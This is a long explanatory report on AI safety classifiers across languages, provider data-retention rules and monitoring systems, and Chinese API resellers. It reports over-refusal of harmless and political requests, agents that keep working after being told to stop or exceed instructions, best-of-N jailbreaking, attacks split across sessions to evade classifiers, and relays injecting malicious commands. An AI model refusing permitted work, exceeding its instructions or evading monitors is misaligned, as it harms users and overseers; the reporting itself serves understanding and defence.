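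Token counts could matter for Anthropic's probe too, because it averaged its score over 16 tokens. If a word takes one token in English and five in another script, it fills almost a third of that window instead of a sixteenth. Nobody has shown that this causes many false flags. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined wrongful refusals to rewrite hateful text in neutral language. These refusals were common in Spanish and rare in Chinese, and text length in tokens did not explain the difference.

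Finally, a single threshold can block more harmless requests in one language than in another. Suppose the scores of harmless English requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then blocks 1% of these requests. If harmless Thai requests have an average score of 1 and the same spread, the same threshold blocks about 9% of them.

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, measured this effect on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic in 16 African languages. The system labelled the articles it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. With one threshold for all languages, it met its reliability target on average, but only 79.5% of its automatic labels for Somali articles were right. A separate Somali threshold raised this to 94.4%, but people then had to handle 43% of the Somali articles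 instead of 9.5%. Setting a threshold took only 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, so a provider could do the same for a safety classifier. HaloGuard's developers set separate thresholds for different kinds of harm, but do not describe separate ones for languages.

### Harmless requests blocked

HaloGuard's developers also published error rates by language group. These are the results for the smaller of their two models.

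| Language group | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Southeast Asian languages, such as Thai and Indonesian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic languages, such as Hindi and Bengali | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The HaloGuard report's table omits the number of prompts per group. Even the English rate is high, probably because many of the harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates. The larger model did somewhat better but still blocked 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts, compared with 16.1% of English ones.

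The developers attribute the gap to a shortage of harmful training examples in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, but their figures don't fit this explanation. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% of the data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the classifier did far better.

In this test, results for Chinese and the Arabic-script group were about as good as for English. The heaviest over-blocking affected the languages of countries Anthropic serves, such as India, Thailand and Indonesia. A user in Mumbai blocked by such a classifier might suspect a restriction on India when the cause was a poorly trained filter.

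Other tests found no consistent disadvantage for languages other than English. They mostly measured refusals by the model itself, which can happen without a separate classifier. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. About 62% of the refusals involved race or ethnicity, which suggests that particular English words triggered them. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear gap between English and the six African languages tested. But they gave more off-topic answers in the African languages, which a count of refusals alone would miss.

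The language the rules are written in can matter, as well as the user's language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test published by Mozilla.ai, used 30 asylum-related questions, each in English and Persian. Three automated judges scored chatbots' answers against a written policy. When only the policy's language changed, one judge, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. Another, FlowJudge, changed its score that much in at most 3.3% of cases. Glider scored each case only once, so some of its changes may have been random.

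The third judge, based on GPT-5-nano, made some of its worst errors in English. With the English policy, it rejected 11 of one chatbot's 30 English answers, while a human reviewer rejected none. It rejected 7 of the same chatbot's Persian answers, compared with the reviewer's 2.

### Harmful requests missed

The evidence on missed harms is also mixed. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful prompts in English and 100 in Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English prompts but only 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from 100% to 7%.

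Government AI safety institutes found smaller gaps in a joint exercise, for which they translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models in ten languages, including Persian, Mandarin and Cantonese. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the results stayed within about 10% to 15% of those in English.

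*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, found that some models gave unsafe answers more often in English than in languages with less training data. It collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 configurations, many of which were the same model with different sampling settings. This was true of 22 configurations, 16 of which were versions of xAI's Grok. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The study found that failure to understand the other languages explained very little of the difference.

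Translated tests may also miss harms that depend on local law or custom. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) therefore generated its prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, using rules from local regulations, and tested 11 existing safety classifiers. PolyGuard's Qwen-based model caught 67% of plainly worded violations and wrongly flagged 22% of harmless prompts. When prompts were disguised as professional or official enquiries, it caught only 21% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts. These rates combine all the languages, so they don't show which language's speakers were worst affected. PolyGuard also ran without the local rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each prompt, caught 94% of the plainly worded violations and 72% of the disguised ones.

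### Political criticism and the country discussed

A model may also refuse because of the country a request is about. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against such criticism, and 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

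The study varied the country discussed, but not the user's language or location. Every request was in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the 34% figure does not show how the models treat someone in Bangkok or someone writing in Thai. The researchers also switched off the cloud companies' content filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves.

Even so, the results matter to people who are allowed access under every rule. A Thai student in Melbourne might be refused a flyer criticising Thailand's king, while a British classmate gets one criticising King Charles. The outcome would depend on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of those about the permissive places, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan,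 compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

Other studies have varied the language. Fortune (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, which is a difference in content, not access. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study by Pan and Xu in which models developed in China refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. *PowerBench*'s own tests of 22 models included no requests about Chinese politics, and the models refused requests in Chinese about as often as the average across eight languages.

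## The 30-day retention rule and its replacement

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also began requiring that all prompts to its Mythos-class models, and all their responses, be stored for 30 days. The rule applied even to businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Many banks, law firms and healthcare providers found it hard to accept, and by late November Anthropic was letting some customers hold the records themselves.

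### Who can read the records

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the current rule for covered models, which are those Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. So far these are versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic can add later models. A business that uses only Opus, Sonnet or Haiku models keeps its existing arrangement.

Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless the law requires keeping it or Anthropic's automated safety systems have flagged it. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years. If a classifier wrongly flagged one of a virologist's conversations every week, after two years Anthropic could be holding about 104 of her harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* words the exception more narrowly, as text "subject to a safety investigation", so it is unclear whether a classifier's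 flag alone is enough for Anthropic to keep text beyond 30 days.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed review only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request, and said the reviewers' software prevented copying and downloading. The current version mentions flags only as an example and no longer mentions copying. Anthropic now promises less than it did in June, though what its reviewers do may not have changed.

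Anthropic also says that it never trains models on retained data without the customer's express permission.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The 30-day period is the same everywhere, but the company that handles the records depends on where the customer buys access.

| Where the customer buys access | Who handles the records | What a ZDR customer must do to use Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, including its version on Amazon's cloud | Anthropic | Turn on retention in a separate workspace |
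| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Turn on retention in Bedrock |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Turn on retention in Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Use a separate Azure subscription |

A workspace is a part of a customer's account with its own settings. A bank could turn on retention in a workspace for marketing copy and keep ZDR in another that handles loan applications. But ZDR is unavailable for every model in a workspace with access to Fable, so the marketing team would lose it for Opus too.

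Microsoft's customers got no exemption. *Stored for 30 Days?* (2026), a blog post published two days after the launch, adds that the rule also applied to Fable in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. The rule could therefore cover programmers who had no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic now lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR on Fable to their own business customers, but it does not name those products.

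### An attack in six ordinary requests

Suppose an intruder sends Claude six requests over two weeks, each in a new session. The intruder first asks for a list of the software on a company's public servers, then for an explanation of a recent security update and a script that checks whether some passwords still work. Next come requests for a description of an unfamiliar database, a command that compresses a folder and uploads it, and help with a firm letter about a payment. An IT department might send any one of these requests, but together they look like a break-in followed by extortion.

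Reading the six requests together can make an attacker much easier to identify. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and each request is five times as common among attackers as among other users. After one request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 1 in 2,000. After all six, it is 61%, if the requests are independent pieces of evidence. A system that deletes each request after answering it starts again from 1 in 10,000 every time. Even at 61%, the account could easily belong to someone else, such as a penetration tester, who might send the same six requests.

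Real attacks are spread out in this way. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

Anthropic's help page gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 92%. This example is a weaker argument for storing text, because a count of blocked requests would reveal the attack, and Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR. The intruder's six requests are harder to catch without stored text, because none of them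 has to trigger a classifier.

It's less clear why the period should be 30 days. The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". That supports keeping text for a while, but a week might be enough to detect many attacks. A longer period lets Anthropic search older traffic when it learns of a new technique, though an attacker who knows the limit can spread an attack over two months.

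### Why correcting mistakes also takes stored text

Anthropic also needs examples to fix false positives. If a log records only that the biology classifier gave a request a high score and blocked it, an engineer can't tell whether the user asked about giraffes or about making a virus more infectious. With the text of the request, the engineer can see what misled the classifier, look for similar cases, and check whether the next version still blocks them.

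Thirty days is short for that last step. An engineer who wanted to test September's classifier on the harmless requests that June's classifier had blocked would find most ordinary traffic deleted, though the flagged requests might survive under the two-year exception. The users most affected by false positives therefore lose the most privacy, and their conversations are the most useful for correcting the classifier.

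The promise about training does not prevent this work. Anthropic's engineers could study a mistaken flag and have a model write similar examples, much as they produced the original training data for the constitutional classifiers. They could also learn from consumers' chats or volunteers, but a drug company's mistaken flags probably involve documents that few consumers would upload.

### ZDR contracts and duties to clients

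The rule did not override existing ZDR contracts. If a ZDR customer sends a request to Fable without turning on retention, Anthropic returns an error. The customer can still use other models under ZDR, but loses access to the best ones. Because the rule also covers future models with similar capabilities, ZDR customers would eventually have been limited to an older generation.

For many businesses, turning on retention meant breaking commitments to others. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that enterprises which add a vendor that holds their data may have to notify all their customers and change contracts. Some also handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. If a law firm in Milan has told its clients that no outside company stores their files, it can't use Fable on those files,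 even if no reviewer ever opens them.

Confidentiality laws don't always require ZDR, however. For American health records, Anthropic offers an arrangement named after HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It allows some storage and relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs. An American hospital's own contracts and policies may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the law, although only some configurations of the arrangement include the covered models.

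Anthropic also had a commercial reason to give way. It earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to list its shares, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### European data-protection law

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the law when it says that storing proprietary data violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to the formula for a new alloy, for example. It also allows a company to store personal data for a specific purpose, if the company has a legal basis and keeps only the data it needs for as long as it needs it.

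Data minimisation, the last condition, is the hardest for the 30-day rule to meet. Anthropic can point to a short, fixed period, a security purpose and strict limits on who reads the text. But the rule covers all traffic, including a payroll clerk's questions about holiday pay, and most of that traffic will never help to catch anyone. The rule is also harder to defend because of Anthropic's later system. A regulator who accepted in June that Anthropic had to hold the records itself might doubt it in December, after Anthropic had shown that customers could hold them.

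Under the GDPR, a hospital that uses Claude is normally the data controller, and Anthropic is a processor acting on the hospital's instructions. If Anthropic decides to keep the hospital's prompts for its own safety purposes, a regulator could treat Anthropic as a controller for that use. Anthropic would then need its own legal basis for keeping the prompts, and might have to inform the patients whose data they contain.

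Sending personal data from Europe to the United States requires a further legal mechanism, such as the EU–US Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission. Zero-data-retention customers already needed one if their requests went to American servers. Retention extends the text's exposure there from seconds to a month. Storing the records in Frankfurt would not fully solve the problem, because European regulators also treat access from the United States as a transfer.

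### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent releases had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a four-step system that would not require this.

1. A customer sends a request through the API. OpenAI's existing safeguards check it on its own, as they already do under ZDR.
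2. The prompt and answer go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
3. An automated system reads related conversations together and looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards or an agent that keeps working after the user tells it to stop.
4. If the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

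The customer can then investigate with its own records and choose whether to show OpenAI any of them in an appeal. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them and report them as US law requires.

The customer's keys protect stored text, but the automated system can't find patterns in text it can't decrypt. The system therefore needs access to decrypted text that OpenAI's staff can't see. One known method is to run the monitor in a sealed part of a processor that releases decrypted data only to an approved program. OpenAI's preview does not say whether the company uses this method. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until then outsiders could not check the central claim that nobody at OpenAI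 reads the conversations.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The public beta began in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

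As with OpenAI's system, the ordinary classifiers check each request as it arrives. The prompt and answer then move to the customer's own storage account at Amazon or Google. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit log and can encrypt the records with its own key.

An automated monitor scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details, and agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When it finds something, it writes a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security staff investigate. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data never leaves its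 environment. Microsoft Foundry did not yet support EFS in late November.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers | Customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses to |
| What the monitor reads | Related prompts and answers over time | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
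| What the customer sees | The full alert | A Safety Case without conversation text |
| What the provider's staff see | Category and severity of the alert | No conversation text |

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options under EFS, and the customer has to turn on each one, so some EFS customers have more privacy than others. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the records. Under EFS, Anthropic does not run its hosted agents or accept batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later.

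Customers must also handle the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that they now need to staff this work. They are well placed to do it, because a bank's security team knows whether it hired the penetration tester whose requests look like an attack. The bank also needs to know if someone has stolen an employee's password.

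The arrangement works less well when the attacker is the customer or works on the customer's security team, because the warning then goes to the attacker. OpenAI would still learn the alert's category and severity. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible.

Both systems also make it harder for the provider to learn from its mistakes. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use EFS data to train models or classifiers, and that its staff can't read the conversations. If the monitor repeatedly flags a vaccine maker's work as weapons research by mistake, Anthropic may learn why only if the vaccine maker shares the conversations.

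### Zero retention or a new custodian

In August, after Reuters reported the plan but before Anthropic announced it, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a mandatory copy is different from abolishing it. Anthropic nevertheless calls the result zero data retention (ZDR) and, in a passage quoted by CX Today, promises "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)".

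The ZDR label is fair if it means only that the provider stores nothing. Anthropic's documentation explains that "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. But the original ZDR left no copy for safety monitoring anywhere, while EFS keeps one in the customer's cloud account. A thief can steal that copy, a court can order the customer to produce it, and software run by Anthropic or a cloud company reads it again after the model answers.

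How much this matters depends on the customer. The Milan law firm already stores its clients' files, so another copy in its own cloud account adds little risk and breaks no promise about outside companies. A helpline that has promised callers not to keep transcripts could not use EFS without breaking that promise. An employee who uses Claude at work to ask about a medical problem might also prefer that the record be held by Anthropic, where almost nobody can open it, rather than in an account her employer controls.

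The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies to the records, but customers presumably have to keep enough history for the monitor's rolling window, which Anthropic's announcement does not specify.

### Fable 5.2 in December 2026

Anthropic's pages about ZDR for Fable 5.2 are consistent if 30-day retention is the default and Anthropic grants exceptions to particular organisations, but they can seem to contradict each other. The API documentation describes the model as unavailable under the original arrangement, now called "Legacy ZDR", unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. The *Covered Models* page rules out ZDR in one paragraph and offers it to some customers in another. The API documentation mentions EFS in its 4 December version but not in a copy from 25 November.

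| Customer | What happens to text sent to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Individual on a consumer plan | Anthropic stores it under its consumer rules |
| Business without ZDR | Anthropic or the cloud company stores it for at least 30 days |
| Business with Legacy ZDR only | Anthropic rejects the request until the business turns on retention |
| Business with temporary ZDR for Fable | Anthropic does not routinely store it |
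| Business with EFS and its own storage | It goes to the customer's cloud account |

Anthropic introduced the temporary ZDR in September for use until EFS was ready. It covers only a customer's internal business applications, so a bank could use it for a staff assistant but probably not for a public chatbot. Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

Developers who use Claude Code under a company's ZDR agreement depend on the same exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, if their organisation doesn't have an exception, the Fable models are missing from the menu or greyed out.

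The two-year retention rule for flagged conversations still applies to customers with an exception, and Anthropic's API documentation does not exempt EFS from it. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account, in which Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. A law firm would want this settled in its contract before uploading its clients' files.

The June rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. In August 2025 it had announced that it would keep chats for up to five years if a user let it train on them, and would otherwise keep its existing 30-day period. Consumers still can't get ZDR or EFS. A freelance journalist on a Pro plan may have sources who need as much protection as a bank's customers, but her only way to keep her records from Anthropic is to stop using Claude for them.

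### What a government could demand

Storing conversations creates a record that governments can obtain. US investigators with a warrant can demand the conversations from the provider, along with the account records that show who wrote them. A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the demand can also cover records that an American company controls on servers abroad.

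Automatic deletion offers limited protection because US investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can renew the request once. Someone who learns of an investigation on day 20 can't count on the text being deleted on day 30.

Private lawsuits can have the same effect. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected people with no connection to the case and lasted until September. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with ZDR, because the company did not store their data.

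If records are in customer-held storage and Anthropic has no copy, investigators must approach either the customer or the cloud company that holds the encrypted records. A customer that receives a demand will know about it and can contest it. If a French hospital kept its key outside the cloud, Amazon might have nothing readable to hand over. But the hospital also has to give the monitor some way to read the records, and a government might try to order whoever runs the monitor to use that access. Anthropic's September announcement does not discuss this possibility.

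Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies partly because Beijing could force them to hand over data. A European customer has a similar reason to worry about American providers, although US investigators generally need a judge's approval to read stored conversations. The original ZDR offers that customer the best protection, but it doesn't normally cover Anthropic's most capable models.

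## Resellers and what happens to blocked users' data

A provider's privacy promises cover its own customers and its own copy of their text. Many Claude users in China are customers of resellers instead of Anthropic. The resellers' servers relay each request to the model and can copy it on the way. Chinese developers call such a server a transfer station (中转站), and English-language researchers often call it a relay.

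### Who buys and who sells

Most of the buyers are not AI labs. They include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies that send internal work through a relay, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers and academics in China said they preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. According to the same article, people in China can generally keep using a ChatGPT account, while Anthropic closes suspected accounts more aggressively. This helps explain why Claude is so prominent in the trade.

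Few businesses run the whole operation. Some supply accounts, phone numbers and payment cards. Relay operators pool the accounts, issue their own keys to customers and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. Smaller resellers buy access from the relay operators in bulk and sell it to individuals. When a provider closes some accounts, the operator buys others, so the relay can keep running.

Qian gives a typical price of one yuan for tokens that cost $1 from the provider. A yuan is worth about 14 US cents, so the discount is roughly 86%. Operators advertise their prices as multipliers of the official price, so 0.1 means 10%. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) reports multipliers as low as 0.03 and quotes an operator who says anyone with costs below a tenth of the official price usually relies on illicit supply.

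Some of the discount comes from splitting a flat-rate subscription among many users or collecting free trial credits. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, also lists stolen credit cards and fraudulent refund claims, which leave a provider or a cardholder to cover the cost.

### How large the trade is

The best count of relay servers comes from the security company Team Cymru. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI* (Markovic, 2026). The relays were spread over hundreds of networks, and no company hosted more than about 11% of the first 10,867.

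The number of relay servers doesn't show how many customers use them. In one cluster, about 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. But the cluster was not a random sample, some relays may serve only their owner's friends, and a single address may belong to another reseller with thousands of customers.

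Seventeen relays in the cluster sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could indicate large-scale automated querying, but it could not see the prompts. Ordinary coding tools also upload far more than they download, because they resend files and earlier messages at each step.

Payments give another partial view of resellers. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40% of the 100 services it surveyed accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after new American models came out, although Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, could not confirm why. Chainalysis also describes the services as a way around US export controls, but apart from the June order, the model providers chose to exclude China.

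### Testing whether customers get the model they pay for

The relay gives the customer an answer and a model's name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the name was accurate.

The researchers began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Among the 2,113 with public code, they found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, and 21 of these had used at least one reseller. They then searched for the same server addresses elsewhere and identified 17 reseller services used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time of writing.

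The researchers then tested three of the 17 services between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones that sold a wide range of models. They bought access to eight models from each, which gave 24 combinations of service and model, and sent the same questions to these and to the official APIs.

To identify the models, the researchers used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. It sends each model a set of questions, converts the answers into numbers and finds the known model with the most similar profile. The table shows the closest match for each combination.

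| Sold as | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same model | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same model |
| GPT-5-mini | Same model | Same model | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same model | Same model | Same model |
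| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same model | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same model | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from its profile. In tests on servers the researchers had set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce less than one failure on average, so false flags are unlikely to explain eleven failures.

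Among the failures, six combinations matched a weaker model than the customer had ordered, and four matched a newer or larger one. Service A, for instance, appeared to deliver Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who ordered the older 2.0, while charging about seven times Google's price for 2.0.

The fingerprints may also misidentify the substitute model. Services A and E seemed to replace GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small should have done far worse. The services might have sent some requests to GPT-5 and others elsewhere, or used a stronger model that the tool misidentified as GLM.

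### The 37% medical score

The study's best-known result comes from MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers. On a legal test, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than Google's.

Qian cites the medical score as evidence that resellers swap models. The researchers audited three services, not all 17 as Qian says, and all three passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money.

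That explanation is uncertain too. Less reasoning should hurt performance most in competition mathematics, but a separate statistical test found no difference there between the resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash answers and Google's. The test missed 19% of known substitutions in the researchers' own trial, so it is not very sensitive. Still, a fault in how the relays handled the exam questions, such as cutting them short, might also fit the results. The three services had almost identical scores, so they may have shared a supplier or a setting.

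Whatever the cause, a clinic in Chengdu that chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for its published exam scores would have been relying on a service that got most of these medical questions wrong.

### Newer models and padded bills

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The study flagged relays whose answers to factual questions differed enough from the official model's. It flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but their 24 combinations from three services were too few to rule one out.

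Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for the same request. At $5 per million tokens, an extra 60,000 would add 30 cents to each request. The researchers confirmed that customers of one relay paid for the extra tokens, but couldn't tell whether that relay had added hidden text or miscounted.

All 20 services had English interfaces and accepted cards or PayPal, and the researchers sent their requests from the United States. The results are therefore weak evidence about relays that sell only in Chinese. When the researchers retested 35 relay-model combinations after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag.

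### What a reseller can read and keep

Encryption protects a message between the customer and the relay, and again between the relay and the provider, but the relay itself has to decrypt it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay can therefore read the full prompt, the answer and everything that passes to or from the user's tools. For a programmer, this can include a company's source code and passwords.

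The provider's privacy terms don't bind the reseller. Even if Anthropic deletes a conversation after 30 days, the reseller can keep its copy for ten years. Anthropic's terms may not cover the customer either, because the account belongs to someone else. A programmer in Shenzhen who wanted a conversation deleted would have to ask the reseller, who may be anonymous.

Researchers have documented some abuse of this position. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a test of 428 relays by Liu and colleagues, in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious commands into answers and 18 (about 4%) misused login details that passed through them. These shares are small, but a coding tool that acts without asking for approval may run a malicious command before the user sees it. China Newsweek also reports that one relay took cryptocurrency from a researcher's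 wallet.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no cases of malicious insertion in 3,332 answers. They sent single harmless requests and gave the relays no login details to steal, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier test.

An honest operator can also leak data. LiteLLM is a common program for running such servers, and in March 2026 criminals released two versions of it that collected users' login details.

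The evidence that resellers sell customers' conversations is weaker. A lawyer told China Newsweek that people buy conversation records from operators and sell them to AI developers, who value the code and reasoning in them. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the records were the real source of profit. She reports that collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin circulate online, but concludes that systematic selling remains unverified. Later in the same article, she goes further than her evidence by writing that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets".

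Very low prices do not prove that a relay copies its users' data, since stolen cards and free credits could also explain them. Outsiders cannot detect copying from a relay's answers, which are the same whether or not it stores data. A researcher could send distinctive invented text through many relays and look for it in datasets on sale. Finding the text would show a leak, though its absence would prove little.

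People who pass identity checks on a reseller's behalf face a different risk, identity theft. Qian heard in informal conversations that agents recruit people in poorer countries to do this. If someone in Nairobi sells a face scan for a few dollars, criminals could later use it to open a bank account.

### China's crackdown in 2026

The Chinese authorities mostly tolerated the trade until the spring of 2026. In May, an operator in Shanghai who used the name 瓜皮 announced that he was closing his relay. He said police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and had released him on bail. Thirty-seven days is normally the longest Chinese police can hold a suspect before prosecutors approve an arrest. He expected a conviction, and said he had handed over his proceeds and could not refund his customers.

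TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦* reports that his relay took in 3,000 yuan in its first month and more than 50,000 a month by the third. He said he had made no profit. According to China Newsweek, other operators shut down when they heard the news. By August, TMTPost was reporting further detentions and operators who closed their social-media accounts overnight.

On 8 June the Ministry of State Security published a warning, *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). The ministry said some relays kept and resold customers' data, passed off weak models as strong ones, planted malicious code or sent data abroad without the required security assessment. The warning named no companies and gave no figures, so it is better evidence of the government's concerns than of how common these practices are. The ministry also mentioned a campaign by the national internet regulator against abuses in AI services.

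In Sinocism's translation, the warning says relays offer services that "fill a market gap". It advises users to choose authorised platforms and remove sensitive details before sending anything, but does not tell them to stop using foreign models. *如何甄别靠谱的“AI中转站”* (杨, 2026), an article in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, likewise distinguishes licensed cloud platforms and companies that resell official access from illicit pools of shared accounts.

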